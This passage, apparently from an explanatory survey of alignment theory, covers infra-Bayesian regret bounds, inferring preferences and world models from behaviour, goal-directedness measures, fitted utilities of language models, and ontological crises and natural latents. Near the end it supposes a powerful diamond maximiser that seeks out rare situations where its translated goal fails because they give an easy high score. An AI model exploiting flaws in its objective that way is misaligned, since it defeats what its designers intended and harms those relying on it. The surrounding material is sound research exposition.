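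A second experiment tested the agent's caution. The agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one of which paid out more often. In risky worlds, the better-paying lever also had some chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worst. When 99% of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophic loss in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that began with only a 1% probability of being in a risky world.

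That Bayesian had started with a badly wrong prior, and a Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. But when 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian's caution gave it a median *regret* (the amount by which it fell short of the best policy) of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior. The experiment therefore supports infra-Bayesian caution mainly for designers who have reason to distrust their priors and who fear catastrophe more than steady small losses.

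### Regret bounds

An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn, and researchers measure how well by its regret over many rounds. In the simplest setting, a *robust bandit*, the agent chooses an option x in each round. The true hypothesis h* allows a set of distributions over outcomes for that option, an adversary picks one of them, and the agent sees the outcome and receives a reward. The agent's regret after T rounds is

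R_T = T × V* − (its expected total reward), where V* = max over x of the worst expected reward that h* allows for x

V* is the most that an agent could guarantee itself per round if it knew h* but not what the adversary would do. Regret is measured against this guarantee, so an agent can have low regret without predicting the adversary. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* introduced this setting and proved a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, for a large class of hypotheses. Ignoring constants, the total shortfall is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the bound on the average shortfall per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

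Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended this to a much more general theory that also covers agents that take several steps per episode. With S states, A actions, and T episodes of H steps each, they prove a regret bound of about H × √(S³AT). The previous bound grew as T^(2/3), which is worse when T is large. Their method predicts by imitating a prediction market, an idea related to logical induction. They also show that the agent doesn't have to stay pessimistic. If the world satisfies a stricter hypothesis that guarantees more reward, an agent with low regret will eventually earn at least about that much.

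Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found the first efficient one, for a special case in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis places linear constraints on an option's average outcome. Their learner keeps a region that summarises the outcomes it has seen. It scores each option by its worst outcome, counting outcomes outside the region for less. It repeats the option with the best score until the average result is too far from the region, then enlarges the region and chooses again.

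If the penalty has size λ, each of these stretches adds at most about λ to the regret, plus about 1/λ for every round. There are about log T stretches, so the total is roughly λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T makes this about √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No learner can do better than √T in this setting, because the setting includes an older problem for which that limit is known. Kosoy and Pathak themselves proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), and report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

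Small changes to the special case make it intractable. If the possible outcomes form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball, then finding the best option is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. In another example, finding the best option is easy but learning is still hard. Infra-Bayesian theory therefore now has good guarantees for a wide range of problems but fast algorithms for very few of them. The guarantees also come from settings where each round or episode starts afresh, so they don't cover an agent whose first mistake could be permanent.

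### Where the utilities come from

All these decision theories share a formula that contains a utility function U, and none of them restricts what U can be. Yudkowsky and Soares accept Joyce's view that such theories differ only over how an agent should judge what its actions would lead to, and aren't competing accounts of value. Each theory applies equally well to an agent that wants to be rich and to one that wants as little money as possible. In Newcomb's problem, the second agent takes both boxes if it follows functional decision theory and only one if it follows causal decision theory.

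A logical inductor has no utility function. The dollars in its market serve to correct its probabilities, and it doesn't try to earn them. One could combine it with a utility function that is well defined but slow to compute, and let it estimate the utilities before the calculation finishes. Some later models also treat utilities as estimates. But here the function's definition already fixes the correct utilities, so estimating them would be value learning.

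Levine compares the utility maximiser with a model from neuroscience that describes an agent's goal as a probability distribution g over the observations it would like to receive. For example, an animal whose g puts nearly all the probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising and acts to warm up. Apart from a term that rewards gathering information, the model is equivalent to maximising a utility equal to the sum of log g over the observations. Like U, g has to be supplied.

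In both Appel and Kosoy's framework and Kosoy and Pathak's, the learner knows the reward function before the first round. Suppose the delivery robot learns by one of their methods, and its reward function subtracts 2 for every complaint. It could learn that driving across a lawn leads to a complaint with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, expect to lose up to 1.4 per crossing, and go around when the detour would reduce its reward by less than that. If its reward function ignores both lawns and complaints, it can learn the same range of probabilities but will keep driving across lawns.

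## Working out from behaviour what an agent wants

A robot that steers around lawns may value them, or it may just have a habit of turning at the edge of the grass. A theory of value formation needs to distinguish these cases, because the robot has acquired a value only in the first. Nobody writes a utility function into a trained robot, so the most obvious evidence is its behaviour. But behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent wants, though much better evidence of what it knows.

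### Three explanations of a tea drinker

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. These numbers represent what the person wants, as a utility function does, and are not signals she receives. The *planner* p turns R into a policy and contains all her good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

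Suppose a woman always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs explain this:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and likes tea | Picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| She is perfectly anti-rational and dislikes tea | Picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| She has no preference and follows a habit | Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

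All three predict tea every time. Asking her doesn't help, because her answers are behaviour too. A planner that makes her choose the opposite of what she wants can also make her say the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy.

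Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The other is that several reward functions may fit what an agent does in one environment, but watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes that ambiguity. No amount of watching solves the problem of the unknown planner, which arises even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

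The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help her. If rewards range from −1 to 1, a helper who always brings tea has a regret of 2, the largest possible, when she values tea at −1 and coffee at 1. Tossing a coin between the two drinks reduces the worst case to 1, and no other strategy does better. In 2017, Everitt and others extended this result to longer tasks, proving that whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

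### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations, which might seem to rule out the anti-rational tea hater as contrived, favours the wrong pairs of planners and reward functions. They use the measure of simplicity from Solomonoff's prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the woman does is 1,000 bits long. Running a planner on a reward function also reproduces what she does, so no pair of planner and reward function can be much shorter than that. Extended to her whole life, the three explanations in the table are that she values each thing she does purely for its own sake, that she hates each thing she does and always picks the worst option, and that she values nothing and has a habit for every situation. Each adds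 only a few instructions to the 1,000-bit program, making say 1,020 bits in all, so all three are very close to the minimum.

A believable account is probably longer, because it has to separate what she wants from her mistakes and specify how large the mistakes are. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If a believable account takes 1,100 bits, each of the contrived accounts is 2⁸⁰ times as probable under the prior.

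Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally, because nobody has formally defined a believable account. Their main evidence is that such accounts include judgements that the behaviour doesn't determine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person may change her mind about whether a choice was rational.

Another of their results doesn't depend on this argument. Reversing both parts of the true pair gives a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, and a reward function with its signs flipped. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. So even if the true account were the simplest, there would be an almost equally simple one in which she wants the exact opposite. The result assumes a programming language in which steps such as flipping a sign are short.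 Someone could design a language that gives the true pair the shortest code, but they would already need to know which pair was true.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, because no observation of behaviour could establish them. The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. This works badly when mistakes are systematic. For example, it would lead us to infer that someone who gives in to the same temptation every evening wants to do so.

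The result shows that any method for learning what an agent wants has to assume something about how wants lead to actions, not that such learning is impossible. We should ask where that assumption came from. For people, we can appeal to our own case, but it is much less clear what we should assume about a trained network.

### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

An observer who already knows what an agent wants can use its behaviour to work out what it knows about the world. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved this for agents that keep doing well when their environment changes. The observer recovers a *causal model*, which specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. Such a model can be used to predict what will happen if someone intervenes to change one of the variables, which a list of correlations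 cannot.

In Richens and Everitt's set-up, the agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the world. An *intervention* fixes the value of some variable or changes it by a rule, such as swapping yes and no. The agent knows which intervention is in force and chooses a policy for it without new practice. They compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment, and who has to make good decisions from the first day.

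The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. The following example adds numbers to Levine's illustration of a choice between two treatments. An illness is either bacterial or viral, and the agent can't see which. Treatment A cures only the bacterial kind and treatment B only the viral kind. A cure has a utility of 1 and a failure 0. In the ordinary ward, the agent always chooses A. From this, an observer can infer only that the agent's behaviour fits a ward where at least half the cases are bacterial.

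Let p be the share of bacterial cases, which the observer doesn't know. The observer now sets up a mixture. With probability q the next patient comes from the ordinary ward, and otherwise it is someone whose illness the observer has set to viral. The agent knows q but not where the patient came from. Treatment A works with probability qp and treatment B with probability 1 − qp, so the two are equally good when

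q × p = 0.5

The observer lowers q from 1 and finds that the agent switches from A to B at q = 0.625. Therefore p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

The observer can then vaccinate everybody in the ordinary ward and repeat the procedure. If the switch now comes at q = 0.8, the bacterial share among vaccinated patients is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Vaccination changes which kind of illness people have, so the causal model needs an arrow from vaccination to illness. If the switch point hadn't moved, there would be no arrow. Repeating this for each variable, with the others held fixed, gives the whole graph and all its probabilities.

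Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all environments of this kind, an optimal agent's responses determine the exact causal model of everything that bears on its utility. The exceptions are environments in which effects cancel exactly. If the agent has a small regret δ, the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable. It also excludes cases where the agent's decision changes the environment in ways that later affect its utility, though Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction.

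The calculation requires knowing the utilities. Suppose the agent considers curing a bacterial case twice as important, so that A is worth 2 when it works. The agent is then indifferent when 2qp = 1 − qp, or qp = 1/3, so a switch at q = 0.625 implies that p is about 0.53, not 0.8. The same behaviour therefore fits both an agent that values the two cures equally in a ward where most cases are bacterial and an agent that cares more about bacterial cases in a ward where they make up just over half.

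In this example the observer could separate the two. She could decide each patient's illness with a weighted coin, so that nothing about the ward matters, and see whether the agent switches treatments at a probability of a half or a third. But this assumes that the agent picks the treatment it values more. An agent that wanted patients to stay ill, and always chose the treatment it valued less, would switch at the same points. So the tea drinker's problem returns when the utility function is unknown, and Levine notes that without further assumptions nobody can recover both the goal and the world model, even in principle.

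### Agents that pursue multi-step goals

Most agents of practical interest change their surroundings as they act. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a companion theorem for such agents in *General agents contain world models* (2025). The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between them don't change. The agent receives a goal as input, which can be a chain of up to n sub-goals to achieve in order or a choice between several such chains. The agent doesn't have to be optimal, but it must succeed on every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

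The observer again looks for a switch point, this time by setting either-or goals. Suppose the delivery robot's goal is to try the bridge 100 times and find it open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these alternatives. A competent robot picks the first when k is high and the second when k is low. If it switches near k = 80, the observer can infer that the bridge is open about 80% of the time.

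If P is the true probability of some change of state and P̂ is the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.8 and an agent succeeds only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5), the error is at most 0.08 for chains of 101 sub-goals and at most 0.008 for chains of 10,001. For a fixed δ, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it completes long chains at a fair fraction of the best possible rate.

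No such result holds for agents that care only about their next step. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal for every immediate goal whatever the environment's probabilities are, so we can learn nothing about those probabilities from its behaviour.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly as 1/√n, provided the agent's average regret was low. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* drops the theorem's requirements of full observation and no randomness.

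The world model that Richens and colleagues extract from an agent has to match the actual environment, because otherwise the agent could not have done so well. In this respect, their results are stronger than the older theorems about rational choice. Savage's theorem can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent based on its choices, but those beliefs need not match the real world. One might even be able to assign a world model and a utility function to an agent that acts purely at random.

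Neither theorem provides a way to work out what the agent wants. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the utility function, and in the later paper the observer chooses the goal. The theorems also don't establish how the agent represents its model or whether it uses the model to plan. An observer can calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's policy, but many different internal mechanisms could produce that policy.

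### Measuring whether an agent has a goal

One can also ask a more modest question than which goal an agent has, namely to what degree it acts as though it had one. Kosoy has proposed measuring this by how hard the agent's success would be to match by luck. For a policy π and a utility function U,

g(π, U) = −log₂ (the probability that a randomly drawn policy achieves at least as much expected utility as π)

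The robot with the warning light had four simple policies, with expected utilities of 8.76, 8, 6 and 5.24. A policy drawn at random from the four has a one in four chance of doing at least as well as the best, so the best policy scores 2 bits. Always taking the bridge scores 1 bit, because half of the policies do at least as well. The worst policy scores 0. In a problem with 20 yes-or-no decisions, a unique best policy scores 20 bits.

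We could give any policy a high score by choosing U to fit it, as in Shah's construction. Kosoy's proposal therefore subtracts the length of the shortest description of U from the score. A utility function that lists 20 arbitrary decisions takes about 20 bits to describe, which cancels the 20 bits it adds to the score. "Deliver parcels early" is a short description, and a robot that does this in a thousand different streets adds far more bits to the score than the description takes away.

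One can also use this measure to guess an agent's goal, by finding the U with the best net score. This avoids the tea drinker's problem by assuming that agents succeed at their goals, so an agent that wants one thing and reliably achieves the opposite will count as wanting the opposite. This normative assumption is reasonable for capable agents but poor for people with bad habits. The score also depends on how one draws the random policies.

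MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. To turn this into a number, MacDermott and colleagues ask what we should expect from an agent that pursues U with a given degree of success. Among all the policies with that degree of success they take the most random one, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. When there is a single decision, this policy chooses each action a in situation s with

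probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | a, s])

A β of zero means choosing at random, and higher values mean choosing the better action more reliably. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better the best-predicting β does than a uniform guess at predicting the agent's actions.

In their example, a mouse runs towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best β is log 2, which predicts the mouse's choices exactly. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is

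0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and a mouse that runs at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because knowing about the cheese lets us predict the mouse's behaviour just as well, with a negative β. For the tea drinker, a utility function that favours tea gets the same score as one that favours coffee. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. This would break the tie by assuming that agents try to succeed, an assumption also built into Kosoy's measure.

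They tried their measure on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the full task fell, because more policies did well at it and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

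A goal-directedness score depends heavily on the choice of variables. A utility function over an agent's own actions can make any deterministic policy look perfectly goal-directed, so there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The score may be misleadingly low if the agent cares about something that nobody measured, and it can change in new situations. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as the evidence that certain variables provide about an agent, so a low score doesn't show that the agent lacks goals. They suggest that examining the mechanisms inside a network could eventually work better.

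*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It identifies conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that when researchers look for goals inside a network, it is hard to decide what would count as one. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

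MacDermott and colleagues concede that their scores depend on the observer's choices, but such scores can still be useful for comparisons. Someone studying value formation could choose "the state of the grass" as the variable before training starts, then score the delivery robot at regular intervals in the same streets. A rising score would show that the robot's behaviour was becoming more predictable from a concern with grass. It wouldn't show whether the robot had acquired a value or a habit. Testing the robot in gardens unlike any it had trained on might help, because a habit of turning at one kind of edge should fail there.

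### Fitting utility functions to language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues investigated whether large language models merely repeat opinions from their training data or have developed a coherent system of values that shapes their decisions. They described two possible states of the world, such as a gain of money and a political change, and required the model to choose one. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, and measured how strongly the model preferred each option by the proportion of times it picked that option.

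They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that a noisy chooser may rank the same pair differently on different occasions. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means that a single set of utilities accounts for a large number of separate choices. No set of means could fit a cycle of preferences.

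Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models made more coherent choices. These models were more decisive, their preferences had fewer cycles, and their choices fitted the utility model better. Their preferences over gambles also matched the gambles' expected utilities more closely. Mazeika and colleagues call these value systems emergent because nobody had given the models a utility function.

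The main criticism is that the answers may depend on how the researchers ask. A forced choice doesn't let a model reply that two outcomes are equally good, or that it can't compare them. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent, when it may have no view at all. The statistical model fitted to the answers can't represent a preferential gap, because it puts every outcome on one scale. A standard set of forced choices also doesn't include the small-bonus test that would reveal such a gap.

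There is also direct evidence of instability. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that leading models' answers to survey-style questions about cultural values varied considerably with the questions' format. This is compatible with the finding about coherence, since a model could give consistent answers within each format but different ones across formats. Such a model would have a different utility function for each format, and it would be hard to say which of them represented its values.

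Even perfectly stable answers would leave the tea drinker's problem unsolved. A model trained to imitate a thoughtful person with consistent opinions would give consistent answers, and a utility function would fit them well. The model might want what the function favours, or it might have a reliable habit of answering as such a person would. Coherence is evidence against the idea that a model picks up opinions at random from its training data, but not against this second explanation.

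It is therefore still unclear whether language models have utility functions in any sense stronger than a good fit to their answers. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may have to change a model's utilities directly, because adjusting its outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it. That follows only if the fitted utilities help cause the model's behaviour. One could test this by fitting utilities to a model's answers in one format and checking whether they predict its answers in other formats and its actions as an agent with money to spend or files to delete. The capable models in the original experiments are also several generations old now, so the trend they showed may not have continued.

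## Values when the agent's picture of the world changes

The delivery robot's utility function is written in terms of parcels that arrive early, late or never. If an agent replaces its world model with one that describes things differently, its utility function may no longer apply to anything in the new model.

### A machine that wants diamond

Suppose designers build an agent to maximise the amount of diamond in the world. They define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others in a regular lattice. The agent's world model is a list of atoms and their positions, so its utility function can count the carbon atoms with the right neighbours.

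The agent then studies physics and adopts a quantum model, whose states assign numbers to configurations of fields. The model's list of basic objects doesn't include atoms, so a program that searches the list for entries marked "carbon" finds none and returns 0 for every state.

The agent might still act despite this. If it gives the quantum model a probability of 0.99 and the atomic model 0.01, every plan scores 0 in the quantum case, so only the atomic case can make one plan better than another. The agent would then choose its actions as though the atomic model were true, even though it considers that model almost certainly false.

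People who learn quantum physics still recognise diamonds, because physicists can explain how atoms arise as stable patterns in the quantum description. An agent would need some general procedure for finding such patterns. Soares and Fallenstein call this the *ontology identification problem*. They ask how we can take goals specified in one ontology and identify that ontology within a given world model, and for which kinds of world model this is possible.

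Soares and Fallenstein face this problem because they want to score an agent on what happens in the world, not on what it observes. For an agent that learns as Solomonoff proposed, a hypothesis about the world is a computer program whose state is a string of symbols. Even if the program simulates atomic physics, someone has to locate the atoms in that string, and this is harder if the program simulates quantum physics. Diamond is also meant to be an easier case than people's actual goals, which involve notions such as money or human flourishing that nobody can define by an atomic structure.

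### De Blanc's translation between models

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives an early proposal for translating utilities. An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new model in which its original goal may not be well defined. AIXI avoids such crises because its goal concerns only its inputs, which keep the same form whatever it comes to believe. But de Blanc wants agents whose goals concern the world itself.

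His method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Let Tˣ be the table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and let A be the table of probabilities for sensor readings in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

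The agent needs a map φ that gives, for each new state s, a probability distribution over old states r. It can then carry its utilities across:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r), summed over the old states r

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a map ψ from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. For example, the agent can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its current state into the old model with φ, predicting there, and translating the result back with ψ. It compares this with the new model's own prediction. The agent picks the maps that minimise the total mismatch:

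Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The sums over actions compare predicted movements, and the other terms compare predicted sensor readings. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over states. It is zero when two distributions agree, and infinite when the imitation assigns zero probability to something that has positive probability in the model it imitates.

Suppose a robot believes that it is in a corridor with two squares. Moving left always takes it to the left square, and moving right always takes it to the right one. Its light sensor reads dark on the left and bright on the right. The robot assigns a utility of 1 to being on the right and 0 to being on the left. It then learns that the corridor has three squares, that each move takes it only one square, and that the sensor reads bright half the time in the middle square.

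The new left square always reads dark, so φ should send it to the old left square, and likewise send the new right square to the old right square. Let p be the probability that φ sends the middle square to the old right square. The old model then predicts a bright reading in the middle with probability p, which matches the new model if and only if p = 0.5.

The movements lead to the same answer. In the old model, one move left from the right square reaches the left square, but in the new model it reaches only the middle, so the models agree better if the middle counts as left. One move right from the left square is an equally strong reason to count the middle as right. The total mismatch is smallest when p is one half:

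| New square | Probability of old left | Probability of old right | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best return map ψ sends the old left square to the new left square with probability about 0.66 and to the middle with probability about 0.34. It sends the old right square to the new right square or the middle with the same probabilities.

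De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a four-square corridor, then discovers that the corridor has five squares. His program started with random mappings between the old and new corridors and improved them in small steps. It often got stuck on inferior answers, but the best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old interior squares. As hoped, only the right end kept a utility of 1.

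The utility of 0.5 in the smaller example is harder to defend. If the robot valued the right square because it could see a painting from there, the middle square might be worth about half as much. But if the right square has the only charging socket, the middle square is worth nothing. The method can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the movements and sensor readings, not the reason the robot valued the right square.

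### Old concepts that match nothing

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned. If an agent built at the time to fill jars with phlogiston later learned modern chemistry, we might want it to conclude that its goal was a mistake, but de Blanc's method wouldn't usually allow that.

In the old model, putting charcoal in a jar leads to the state "this jar contains phlogiston". If φ never mapped a new state to that one, the translated model would give zero probability to an outcome that is certain in the old model, and the mismatch would be infinite. The method therefore has to match phlogiston to something in modern chemistry, probably whatever behaves most like it, and the agent might go on filling jars with charcoal.

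The method can also fail when the new model predicts an observation that the old one rules out. Suppose the robot in the two-square corridor has a sensor that reports "left end", "right end" or "neither", as in de Blanc's experiment. The old model never predicts "neither", but the new middle square always produces it. Every φ then has an infinite mismatch, so the method can't choose between them. The designers could avoid this by including a small chance of sensor error in the old model.

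De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models. The diamond agent would need a translation between models with far more states than anyone could list. The method also doesn't cover continuous models or an agent that gets new sensors. De Blanc hopes others will find better methods, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their beliefs change.

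### Natural latents

We can ask which of a model's concepts are certain to have a counterpart in any other good model, instead of translating the whole model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) answers this question for *latents*, the variables that a model uses to explain observations but that are not directly observed. The bias of a coin and the temperature of a gas are both latents.

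Suppose Alice flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and divides the results into two halves, X₁ and X₂, of 500 flips each. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions for a latent Λ:

- **Mediation.** The parts are independent given the latent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). If Alice doesn't know the bias, seeing 350 heads in the first half gives her good reason to expect about 350 in the second. If she already knows that the bias is 0.7, the first half tells her nothing more about the second.
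- **Redundancy.** Each part is enough to recover the latent: H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every part i. H is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing the part, and ε is a small number. Either half of the flips gives an estimate that is usually within about 0.04 of the coin's true bias.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Whether a variable qualifies depends on how the data is divided into parts. A single coin flip reveals very little about the coin's bias, so the bias is not redundant across individual flips.

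A latent can meet one condition and fail the other. The exact bias satisfies mediation perfectly, but 500 flips can't determine it to ten decimal places. It is easy to tell from either half whether the coin favors heads, unless the coin is nearly fair. But knowing this doesn't make the halves independent, because the coin could still land heads 60% or 90% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent when the parts are large enough.

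Temperature is their standard example. We can find the temperature of a gas in equilibrium by measuring any moderately large region of it. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motions in one region give us almost no further information about those in a distant region.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's main tool is a theorem that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Intuitively, the mediating latent must contain whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common, since otherwise the two parts would still be correlated given that latent. A redundant latent can be determined from either part alone, so it is something the parts have in common.

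When the theorem's conditions are only approximately true, its conclusion still holds to within a bounded error. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first was mostly heads. This is small because the batches are likely to have different majorities only if the coin's bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which is true of about 6% of coins. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

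Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. They may have learned entirely different models. The translation theorem states that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy, so Bob's latent determines it by the earlier theorem. The converse holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Once he knows X₁, X₂ gives him no further information about X₁, and the same is true with the two swapped. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they are the same concept under different names.

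### What natural latents would mean for values

De Blanc introduces ontological crises with an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent's model defines temperature by the movement of atoms, so its goal is no longer defined after it adopts quantum physics. If its designers had instead identified temperature as the natural latent shared by regions of the gas, the quantum model would have to contain it too, because any set of latents that explains how those regions are related determines the temperature by some function f. The agent can then evaluate the new latents by U₁(Λ_new) = U₀(f(Λ_new)). This has the same form as de Blanc's translation, but a theorem guarantees that a suitable f exists.

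For diamond, redundancy alone may be enough. Any fragment of a large diamond shows that the stone is diamond. Fragments of the same stone also share impurities, so knowing only that they are diamond doesn't make them independent. But since a mediating latent determines every redundant latent, any new model that fully explains what the fragments have in common also determines whether they are diamond.

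In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposes that most human concepts are useful summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same ones. If that is true, an AI system's model will contain counterparts of the concepts people use to describe what they want, and these counterparts will survive later changes to the model. Shared concepts would also help with a related problem described in *Values*. People and AI systems will have different world models, so aligning their values requires some translation even if neither model changes.

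Wentworth and Lorell cite several observations as evidence of convergence. Babies can learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could refer to. Researchers find interpretable features inside neural networks. Parts of separately trained networks can often be combined successfully. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different networks largely converge on common representations.

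This is reasonable evidence that concepts often converge, but not evidence that they converge because they are natural latents. Many of the networks learned from text and pictures that people made, so some of the agreement with human concepts may come from the data. Levine asks whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express, and treats natural latents as only "a first answer".

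The theorem also may not cover the concepts that matter most to people. For example, nobody can tell from one person's share whether a division of money is fair, so fairness isn't redundant across the shares. It might be redundant across other parts, such as several people's accounts of the division, but someone would have to find those parts. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

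The theorem also assumes that the two models make the same predictions about the parts, but agents often replace a model because its predictions were wrong. For example, the robot's two corridor models disagree about where one step leads, so the theorem doesn't apply to their predictions of movement. This is less of a problem for the diamond agent, which can use observations that atomic and quantum physics both predict correctly.

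The most serious difficulty for an agent that *maximises* something is that the guarantees hold only on average across the situations the models predict. A powerful diamond maximiser might create materials that nobody has ever seen. An average error of a tenth of a bit could still allow complete failure in those rare cases, and the agent would have a reason to seek them out if they were an easy way to get a high score.

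### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has developed another theory of shared concepts, called *condensation*. It covers whole systems of latents, whereas the theory of natural latents deals with one at a time. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible.

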